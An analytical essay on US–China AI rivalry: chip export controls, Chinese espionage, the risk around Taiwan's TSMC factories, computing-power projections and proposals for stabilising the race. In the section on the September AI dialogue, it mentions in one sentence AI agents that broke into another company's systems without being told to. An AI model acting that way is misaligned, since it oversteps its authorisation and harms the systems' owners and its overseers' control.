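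These restrictions are public, legal under Chinese law and easy to reverse, and they have won concessions. A government that can get chip rules relaxed this way has little reason to risk a war over them. The leverage will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, but that takes years. Even before then, it may fail against a secret American dash for superintelligence, because a president who believed he was close might accept a shortage of magnets.

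### What China has done so far

The known Chinese operations against American AI companies aimed to steal rather than destroy. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent malicious emails to its employees, without success. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while planning to start a business in China. Anthropic also accuses several Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, which depends on American laboratories continuing to produce good ones.

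Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The purpose was espionage. There is no public evidence of a Chinese attempt to delay an American training run or data centre, though covert sabotage might look like an accident. As long as Chinese laboratories can learn from American models, sabotage would damage something China uses. Tighter limits on copying models and renting chips weaken that reason for restraint.

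The Chinese operation closest to sabotage targeted infrastructure rather than AI. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because much of what they had broken into was of little use for spying. Data centres need electricity, so the same access could slow American AI. China denies responsibility, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

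## The Chinese temptation to move on Taiwan

Nearly all American AI companies use chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. If the factories stopped, American companies would lose most of their new chips, while export controls already deny China the best ones. Some analysts therefore worry that the controls have given China another reason to attack.

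### The silicon shield

The older view is that Taiwan's chip factories keep it safe. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. Asia Times describes a version in which China will not attack because a war would interrupt the supply of chips its own economy needs. Other countries need the chips too, which makes them more likely to defend Taiwan.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls are undoing the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. China had good reason to spare factories that sold it the best chips, but it has much less reason to spare factories that make them only for its rival. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was pulling irreversibly ahead in AI, they might see an attack as a way to both unify the country and close the gap. *Superintelligence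 Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and even give China a decisive lead in AI.

The controls weaken only one of the two ways Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack, though. They reduce what China would lose in a war, but the United States still needs the factories, and its growing use of AI gives it more reason to fight for them. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would therefore do the most damage to American AI when Washington was most likely to intervene.

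China also still depends on Taiwan for ordinary chips. It gets about a third of its semiconductors there, according to Asia Times, and its factories put many of them into phones, computers and cars for export. TSMC sells much less to China than it used to. Chinese customers provided less than a tenth of its revenue in 2025, and North American customers about three-quarters. But the Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories smuggle or rent also come from Taiwan, and those laboratories still do most of their training on Nvidia hardware. Losing Taiwan's production would therefore set back Chinese AI too, though much less than American AI.

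### Where TSMC makes its chips

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. TSMC's main advanced site outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, Arizona, where President Trump attended the start of work on a fifth chip factory, or fab, on 4 December 2026. The company plans to spend $265 billion in the United States, and The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that it is also considering a site in Texas. The table combines that report with Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*; Brown (2026), *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*; and Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*.

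| Arizona plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nanometres | in mass production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nanometres | installing machines, mass production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nanometres and below | machines due in September 2027, mass production by 2030 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nanometres and below | site preparation under way in July 2026 |
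| Fifth fab | 2 nanometres and below | construction began in December 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | – | due to open by 2029 |

The first fab already makes a lot of chips. Apple's Tim Cook expects Apple to get more than 100 million from it in 2026, according to Trading Center, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. But most Apple chips are small, and an AI chip uses far more silicon.

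AI chips need fewer wafers than one might expect. An Nvidia Blackwell has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Roughly 60 such dies fit on a wafer, and if 70 per cent of them work, the wafer yields 21 Blackwells. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. If all of them were Blackwells, they would need about 23,000 wafers a month, roughly the output of one large fab. In an emergency the American government could give Nvidia priority over Apple and AMD and have a substantial share of Nvidia's processors made in Arizona.

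Nvidia began making Blackwell dies in Arizona in October 2025, but the dies go to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress this dependence, along with TSMC's research in Taiwan, and doubt that the United States can achieve much independence before 2030. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to open a plant near Phoenix in 2028. American dependence on Taiwan for AI chips may therefore fall fairly suddenly once packaging is available in the United States, even if Taiwan still makes most of the world's advanced wafers.

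Taiwan will keep that majority for a long time. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. Once TSMC has built everything it has announced, Arizona will have about 30 per cent of its capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwanese officials called moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip capacity "impossible".

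### Two years without Taiwan

Suppose that Taiwan's factories stop on 1 January 2027. In May 2026 the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Seven more months at 2026 rates of supply bring them to about 26 million and 2.6 million. The example makes these further assumptions:

- Without a cut-off, American designers' output doubles each year from 28 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly the growth Epoch AI expects at Nvidia, and 72 per cent of it stays in the United States.
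- Chinese factories make 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 2 million in 2028.
- After a cut-off, the United States can still install 3 million that had already left Taiwan.
- In 2028 it gets another 6 million from Arizona, which devotes 10,000 wafers a month to Blackwells and sends them to South Korea or to new American plants for packaging.

| Situation | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
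| Start of 2027 | 26 million | 2.6 million | 10 to 1 |
| End of 2028, no cut-off | 147 million | 5.6 million | 26 to 1 |
| End of 2028, after a cut-off | 35 million | 5.6 million | 6 to 1 |
| End of 2028, after a cut-off that also halves Chinese output | 35 million | 4.1 million | 9 to 1 |

The United States loses more than 90 per cent of the chips it would have added after the cut-off, so Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right about how lopsided the loss would be. But two years later it still has six times as much computing power as China, or five times as much if Arizona contributes nothing. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei, China would probably not catch up with the American stock before 2031.

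The last row may be the most realistic. SMIC needs spare parts, chemicals and silicon from Japan, Europe and the United States, and those governments would probably block the exports if China were at war with Taiwan.

The effect on AI would also be slow. A training run already under way would continue, because its chips are in American data centres. Washington could also order companies to move chips from serving customers to training, which would be easier in wartime. The loss would hurt later, when laboratories wanted to build clusters several times larger and could not. A cut-off would therefore do little to stop an American dash to superintelligence that could succeed within a year, but it would matter more if superintelligence needed several more years of growth in computing power.

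A major disruption in Taiwan would affect other industries sooner than AI. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites studies estimating that such a disruption could raise American prices for logic chips by more than 50 per cent and impair military readiness. These effects might matter more to a Chinese general than the effect on AI.

### A closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Beijing has a reason to act soon, because cutting off Taiwan's chips will do less damage once American factories can meet more of US demand. A few Chinese commentators have made the same point. Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a state-linked think tank, said in May 2022 that China must "seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She complained that the company was hurrying to move production to the United States and said China must not let it succeed. She was not speaking for the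 government, and she was talking about chips in general, a few months before the first AI chip controls.

Even without the Arizona fabs, Beijing would gain less from a cut-off the longer it waited, because the United States would keep the chips already in its data centres. In the example, the American stock grows from 26 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 to 66 million a year later and 147 million a year after that. If Beijing waited until January 2029, the United States would start the cut-off with 26 times as much computing power as China, instead of 10 times.

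Waiting also has advantages for Beijing, because its army is improving and its chip factories will be better able to use a delay in the 2030s than they are now. The United States would be most dependent on Taiwan if a cut-off came in 2027, but China could not yet benefit from it. By 2032 China would be better prepared, but the United States would have an enormous stock of chips and its own packaging plants. There may therefore never have been a good time to attack Taiwan for the sake of AI alone.

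### Invasion, blockade and destruction

An invasion is the only kind of attack that could give Beijing the island, but it would probably not give it working chip factories. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that nobody could run them by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC can disable the EUV machines remotely. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* considers ways Taiwan could keep the industry out of Chinese hands, including destroying or sabotaging the factories and evacuating essential staff. China would end up with buildings and perhaps some of the engineers, who could help SMIC over the years.

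In *Silicon Hegemon* (2023), Collins of Rice University's Baker Institute and Erickson of the US Naval War College ask whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading. If Taiwan accepted unification under pressure, the factories and their staff would still be there. Washington would have to either cut off TSMC and lose its own chips or let China control the supply. Unification without a war would help Chinese AI far more than a war would, but Taiwanese voters increasingly reject unification.

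A blockade would be easier to start and to stop. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation describes one that would isolate Taiwan economically and politically. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and stores only about two weeks' worth of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity, so the fabs would soon run short of power. A looser blockade, in which Chinese coastguards inspected ships, might not stop AI chips, because they are light and valuable enough to leave by air. To stop them, China would have to close the airspace, which is much closer to an act of war. The main attraction of a blockade is that Beijing could offer to lift it in return for an end to chip controls, among other things. But a blockade would also give the United States time to organise convoys and move chips out.

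Missiles could stop the chip factories within hours, and they would not have to hit a fab, since a long power cut would be enough. This option fits the AI argument best because it cuts off America's chip supply without a landing, but it does the least for China's real aim of unification. Beijing would have killed people it regards as its own citizens and wrecked the island's most valuable industry, and Taiwan would still be independent in practice.

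China might try to stop TSMC's production covertly with a computer virus. In August 2018 a virus that TSMC had let in by accident shut down some of its production for about three days. But a stoppage of a few weeks would do American laboratories little harm, and a longer one would be difficult to pass off as an accident.

### What a war would cost China

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output. China's output would fall by about 17 per cent and America's by about 7 per cent. A blockade would reduce China's output by about 9 per cent and America's by about 3 per cent. China therefore has more to lose in the economy as a whole, although the United States has more to lose in AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that China already has high youth unemployment, a property slump and nervous investors.

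The attack might also fail. In 2023 the think tank CSIS published a war game in which China invaded Taiwan in 2026. In most of the 24 rounds, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, although the Americans lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, and Xi Jinping has been dismissing its leaders for corruption, including He Weidong, one of its most senior generals, in October 2025.

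Beijing can't be sure whether the United States would fight. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November 2025 that a Chinese invasion could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japanese forces to take part under a 2015 law. China responded by cancelling flights and banning Japanese seafood.

Controls on AI chips hardly change what China would lose by attacking Taiwan. They could prompt an attack only if Beijing were already close to launching one for other reasons.

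### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan's war with the United States is the usual warning about what an embargo can provoke. In July 1941 Japan, already at war in China, moved troops into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. The United States had been supplying about four-fifths of Japan's oil, and Japan had roughly two years' worth in storage. Some historians think Roosevelt meant to allow limited sales, but the officials who ran the freeze released no money to pay for oil, so it became a complete embargo. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

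Dale Copeland developed a general theory from cases like this one, most fully in *Economic Interdependence and War*, an article in 1996 and a book in 2015. One school of thought holds that trade prevents war because countries don't want to lose it. Another holds that dependence makes countries anxious, and so more likely to seize what they need. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what a country expects. If p is the probability that trade continues, B the benefit while it does and C the cost of being cut off, the expected value of peaceful trade is

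p × B − (1 − p) × C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of trade (B) is 10, the cost of being cut off from it (C) is 20, and a war would be worth −5. A country that is 90 per cent sure its trade will continue expects 7 from peace and does not fight. If its confidence falls to 40 per cent, it expects −8 from peace and fights. It switches to war once its confidence falls below 50 per cent, which can happen while trade is still flowing.

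Copeland's theory explains why controls that tighten every year could be more dangerous than their present effect on China suggests. Beijing has little reason to think the remote-access rule of November 2026 will be the last. Japan knew in 1941 that Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China, but no Chinese concession would clearly end the chip controls. Washington has sometimes relaxed them, however.

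The parallel fails in more important ways. Japan could use what it conquered, and by 1943 it was pumping most of the pre-war output of the oilfields in the Dutch East Indies. China could not run TSMC without the countries it had just made its enemies. Oil also kept Japan's whole economy and navy moving, whereas China can build ships, cars and missiles without the best AI chips. China's other trade is thriving, with a goods surplus of over a trillion dollars in 2025, and war would put most of that trade at risk. In Copeland's terms, the cost of being cut off (C) is falling as Huawei makes more chips, and the likelihood of continued trade (p) is still high for nearly everything else China buys and sells.

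A closer parallel would be an American policy of cutting China off from most trade. Beijing does not seem to expect such a policy now, but it might if the United States followed chip controls with broad sanctions on shipping, finance and energy.

### What Beijing appears to intend

In the *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. The agencies thought these leaders would prefer to avoid force and recognised that a landing would be extremely difficult and likely to fail if the United States intervened. They expected Beijing to weigh its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention. The assessment mentioned chips only as something that a war would disrupt.

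This was a change in tone. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027. Many people took that as a deadline, but *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) notes that the new assessment contradicts this interpretation. In late 2025 the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Gulf Daily News. The Pentagon's view is compatible with the new assessment, because armies often prepare for wars that their governments never start.

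The Washington Times (2026) reported that the assessment minimised the threat from China. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version gave little reasoning and came out as Trump was taking a friendlier line towards Beijing. Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found nothing surprising in the assessment, because China has long emphasised its preference for peaceful unification.

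Independent specialists have also doubted that an invasion is the most likely danger. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, about a quarter of the American experts and fewer than a fifth of the Taiwanese experts thought China could carry out an effective invasion at that time. Most in both groups thought it could impose a blockade or a looser quarantine. Hendrycks and colleagues write that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within a decade at 10 per cent or more. A 20 per cent chance over ten years, spread evenly, would be about 2 per cent a year.

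China's own statements seldom connect Taiwan with AI. After the March assessment, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that Taiwan was an internal affair, according to The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). Xi reportedly told the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, in 2023 that Washington was trying to goad him into attacking Taiwan and that he would not take the bait. The American agencies also report that Beijing sees "a U.S. attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise". A government that believes this could easily see chip controls as part of the same plan, but it could just as easily conclude that attacking Taiwan would serve American interests.

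Chips are more likely to make a crisis worse than to start one. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that a Communist Party congress in late 2027, which could be Xi's last as leader, will be closely followed by elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028. If one of these events led to a confrontation, American companies would rush to get chips out of Taiwan before a blockade, and Washington might order TSMC's engineers to Arizona. Both would be sensible precautions, but Beijing could take them as signs that the United States was preparing for war, and would know that its power to cut off America's chip supply was shrinking.

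## What chip sales, reassurance and fabs outside Taiwan would change

Washington could try to make such crises less likely by changing how many chips China can buy, what the US promises to do with its lead, or where TSMC builds. The table shows the likely direction of six proposals' effects on Beijing's fear of being left behind, Washington's ability to dash, China's gain from cutting off Taiwan's chips, and Washington's fear that China will catch up. None of the proposals improves all four.

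| Measure | Beijing's fear of being left behind | Washington's room to dash | China's gain from cutting off Taiwan | Washington's fear of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China more advanced chips | lower, but only with millions of chips | smaller | unclear | higher |
| Tighten controls and promise nothing | higher | larger | unclear | lower until the 2030s |
| Tighten controls and promise restraint | higher, unless Beijing believes the promise | larger | unclear | lower until the 2030s |
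| Build chip factories outside Taiwan | slightly higher | larger | much lower, from about 2029 | little change |
| Make American AI and society harder to hurt | little change | larger | lower | lower |
| Agree not to attack each other's AI | lower | larger | little change | lower |

### How near superintelligence is

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the right policy depends on guesses about three questions. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, the second is whether a country can quickly copy another's breakthroughs, and the third is whether China is racing to build the best systems or mainly trying to use and imitate them. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The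 argument also appears in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Controls matter most if superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. In that case Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them "to the limits of enforceability" at every stage of chipmaking. If copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, they consider chip controls essentially useless. If copying is easy because Chinese laboratories steal or distil American models, the controls still gain the US some time. If AI progress levels off and copying is easy, controls might hinder the spread of American systems abroad.

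They also expect that an American government that reached superintelligence first would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it. Burdette and Demelash consider this the situation most likely to lead to a preventive attack, and tight controls make it more probable. Sullivan sounded more hopeful on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he said hard competition with constant diplomacy could survive "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". He based this on the later Biden years, when the stakes were much lower.

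The Brookings commentary of February 2026 accepts that the answer depends on superintelligence but argues that AI progress has reached a plateau, so strict controls mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Huawei. Epoch AI's index has since contradicted the claim of a plateau. Brookings also pointed to Zhipu's GLM-5, which it said relied entirely on Chinese chips, but Zhipu may now have to delay the next version because it is losing access to foreign chips it rents.

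If superintelligence is far off, looser controls may well be better business, but they would do little to prevent a war because Beijing would have little to fear from the AI gap. If superintelligence is near, more chips would ease Beijing's fear, but Washington would be least willing to sell them.

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely and prefer policies they can reverse if they turn out to be wrong. That favours keeping the controls for now, because Washington can relax a control within weeks, as it did for the H200, but can't take back chips already sold. But each new restriction adds to mistrust, which is also hard to reverse.

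### How many chips would change Beijing's estimate

If a wide gap pushes Beijing towards force, selling it chips should make war less likely. The arithmetic behind the Institute for Progress's estimate of the Chinese lag gives a rough idea of how many it would take. Computing power grows about fourfold a year and better methods make it about three times as productive, so a laboratory's effective computing power grows about twelvefold. A country whose rival has R times as much computing power therefore trails by

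lag in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(12)

The next table applies this to whole countries at the end of 2027. It uses the no-cut-off projection from the Taiwan example, in which the United States has 66 million H100-equivalents and China has 3.6 million before it buys any chips. An H200 counts as one H100. The lag assumes that China cannot copy American models.

| H200s China buys in 2027 | Cost at $30,000 each | American lead in chips | Chinese lag |
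|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 to 1 | 14 months |
| 600,000 | $18 billion | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| 3 million | $90 billion | 10 to 1 | 11 months |
| 10 million | $300 billion | 5 to 1 | 8 months |

The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong would shorten the lag by less than a month. Three million would only keep the ratio at its level at the start of 2027. Nvidia sold China about 80,000 H200s in its latest reported quarter. The effect of sales also depends on the model of chip, since three million H200s have the same computing power as about 20 million H20s or 880,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B300s. H200s would also help China more than Ascends with the same total computing power, because Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia hardware.

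Washington does not allow Blackwell chips to be sold to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that Trump told Fox News that Washington might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. A policy of selling China only superseded chips would be designed to keep it behind, so it would mostly confirm what Beijing already fears.

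Beijing doesn't seem to want many H200s anyway. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips. Beijing is keeping out 600,000 H200s, so permission to buy more is unlikely to make it feel safer. But it does mind further restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. That fits Copeland's theory that countries respond to the trade they expect in future. It suggests that a believable promise to add no more controls could calm Beijing more than a shipment of chips.

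The two governments had a similar understanding for about a year. In their 2025 trade truce, Washington agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, and in November 2026 Washington restricted remote access to chips.

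Selling enough chips to reassure Beijing would also frighten Washington. Ten million H200s would cut China's lag from 14 months to eight, and in the bargaining example Washington had a reason to attack when there were no controls. Bessent already describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A worried president could stop the sales, a much less drastic step than an attack. But the chips already delivered would stay in China, so the danger is greatest if Washington becomes alarmed only after many have been delivered. Smaller sales would avoid this problem but do almost nothing to reassure Beijing.

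Chip sales to China could raise or lower the risk to Taiwan. Buying more chips made by TSMC would give China more to lose if the factories stopped, but it would also leave China better placed to take advantage of an American delay. In the Taiwan example, China ends 2028 with a sixth of America's computing power after a cut-off, or nearly half if it had bought ten million H200s beforehand.

### Tighter controls without reassurance

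Current policy is closest to cutting China off from foreign chips. If China gets no more of them, its lag grows from 11 months to 14 during 2027 in the projection above. That gives Washington more room to dash and less to fear until Chinese chip factories improve.

Beijing's reaction to the November rule is the best recent evidence of how it responds to such measures. The foreign ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to a CNN analysis in HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Two days after the rule came out, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader there. Xi then said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and avoid escalation.

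So Beijing treated the rule as a trade dispute. It could most obviously retaliate by restricting minerals, and Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States are still about 75 per cent below their level before China restricted them, according to a CSIS finding cited in the same analysis. Beijing's response to the rule is reassuring about one more round of controls, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it believed superintelligence was a year away.

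### Tighter controls with promises of restraint

Patell and Guest look for a way for the United States to keep its AI lead without making other countries fear it. They use "trampling" for threatening another country's survival with powerful AI, and "restraint" for a strategy in which the United States shows that it would not do this even if it could. Restraint fits well with tighter chip controls because Washington would not have to give up its controls or its lead, but it would be difficult to convince other countries that the United States would hold back.

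An American promise not to dominate other countries may be hard to believe for two reasons. The first is the power-shift problem. Whatever would make Washington keep its word today may not matter once it has overwhelming power. Losing allies and trade would seriously hurt an ordinary country, but a country that dominated the world might barely notice. The second is the type-shift problem. American leaders may be sincere now, but voters can replace them, and the same leaders may change their minds when domination comes within reach.

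Governments often prove their sincerity by making a sacrifice that an insincere government would not, but this doesn't work well when the United States tries to reassure China. Suppose the United States would lose 0.1 in a war, and domination would be worth 0.5 to an aggressive American government. A well-meaning government would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid a Chinese attack. An aggressive one would give up as much as 0.6, because the attack would also prevent it from achieving domination. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that the well-meaning one would, so Beijing would learn nothing from it.

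Public promises have a similar weakness. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to a rival, especially if the United States gained by it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that the United States could recover by keeping its promise. For example, it could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise, but those assets would have to be worth more to it than domination.

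The strongest commitment would make trampling impossible, for example by ensuring that American AI systems either couldn't design decisive weapons or would refuse to do so for anyone. But developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. China would also have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking much of America's computing power. Even then, ordinary scientific discoveries could lead to weapons, and a system with these limits might help build a successor without them.

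Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures that Washington could start sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The government could change its rules on who may use such systems and how. Diplomats could regularly explain these steps, which would at least show Beijing whether American intentions were changing.

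Beijing does not have to be fully convinced that Washington will keep its promise. In the earlier bargaining example, Beijing had a reason to attack only if it put the probability of a decisive American breakthrough above about 70 per cent. If it thought the breakthrough was 90 per cent likely, a one-in-four chance that Washington would keep its word would be enough to remove that reason. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up.

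Even one in four may be hard to reach. Beijing has watched American chip policy tighten, loosen and tighten again, and knows that divisions within the Trump administration helped produce the latest restrictions. The Democrats, who also want stricter controls, will take over both houses of Congress in January. This is the type-shift problem with far lower stakes than superintelligence.

### Chip factories outside Taiwan

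The Taiwan example assumed that Arizona would supply 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips, and a cut-off reduced the US lead from 10:1 to 6:1. If Arizona could supply about 45,000, the lead would stay at 10:1 after an attack, but that is far more capacity than Arizona can spare for AI. Keeping the lead would also require packaging plants, which are the more urgent need because Arizona's Blackwell dies still go to Taiwan for assembly.

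Chip factories outside Taiwan would deprive China of a way to slow an American dash, which would make the gap more alarming to Beijing. They would also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan, weakening the remaining half of the silicon shield. China wants the island mainly for reasons that have little to do with AI, so a weaker American commitment might increase the risk of war more than losing the AI motive for attacking reduced it. Either way, Washington would benefit from having an AI industry that no longer depended on the outcome of a war over Taiwan. Factories in Japan or South Korea would be a poorer substitute than ones in Arizona, since Chinese missiles can reach them too.

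### Making AI and society harder to hurt

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims to ensure that the United States can get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whatever course it takes, and keep its options open afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. The strategy combines an AI industry that can absorb an attack with the ability to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

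Spare data centres and stocks of chips would reduce what China could gain from sabotage or a cut-off of Taiwan, but they would also make an American dash safer. Defences against Chinese AI would reduce the reason for a dash. In the earlier example of rushing and care, Washington did better by rushing when its lead was about to fade, unless it expected to live tolerably with a Chinese superintelligence. Protecting power grids, banks and military networks could make that expectation realistic. China could take the same precautions, and better hospitals or safer software in either country would not threaten the other.

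### Agreeing not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes what he calls a mirror image of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and Washington would make this promise public doctrine. He would combine it with better intelligence, enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and protection for society against AI-enabled attacks. He calls the package Resilient Equilibrium.

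Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. A country might be far ahead in mathematics long before it gained anything in biology or strategy. There would be no single moment when one side could seize power, and so no moment when the other had to attack. If he is right, a lag of a year matters much less than Hendrycks and his colleagues fear. If AI that does its own research produces a sudden jump instead, the promise would be under the most strain just when both sides needed it. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected such a jump might be tempted to act.

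Some parts of his package are in tension. He wants transparency, but he also wants to hide and disperse American AI facilities, which would make it harder for Beijing to tell whether a dash had begun. He argues that a country is less likely to act desperately if it has not fallen decisively behind. That reasoning also applies to China, which the chip controls are meant to keep behind. A promise not to attack would also remove one of the few things that might make Washington hesitate before a dash, and either side could break the promise covertly.

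### The dialogue that began in September

The two governments are talking about AI, but not yet about chips, and the talks don't follow any of these proposals. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

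In a speech before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He said they were still setting up the incident channel.

The summit on 19 November added one agreement. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to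 Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

An incident channel could still prevent retaliation for an accident. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington warned it promptly. But the channel is for accidents, so Beijing would not learn from it whether Washington had started a dash. The talks about testing are more relevant to that question, because a country that explains how it tests its best models also reveals something about what they can do.

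Neither government has announced chip controls as a topic for the dialogue. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks at Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting, according to HeadTopics, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists them among the remaining disputes. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement on human control. Keeping the subjects apart protects the safety talks from trade quarrels, but leaves the chip gap, the most likely source of Beijing's fear, to the trade negotiators. They have little time, since Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
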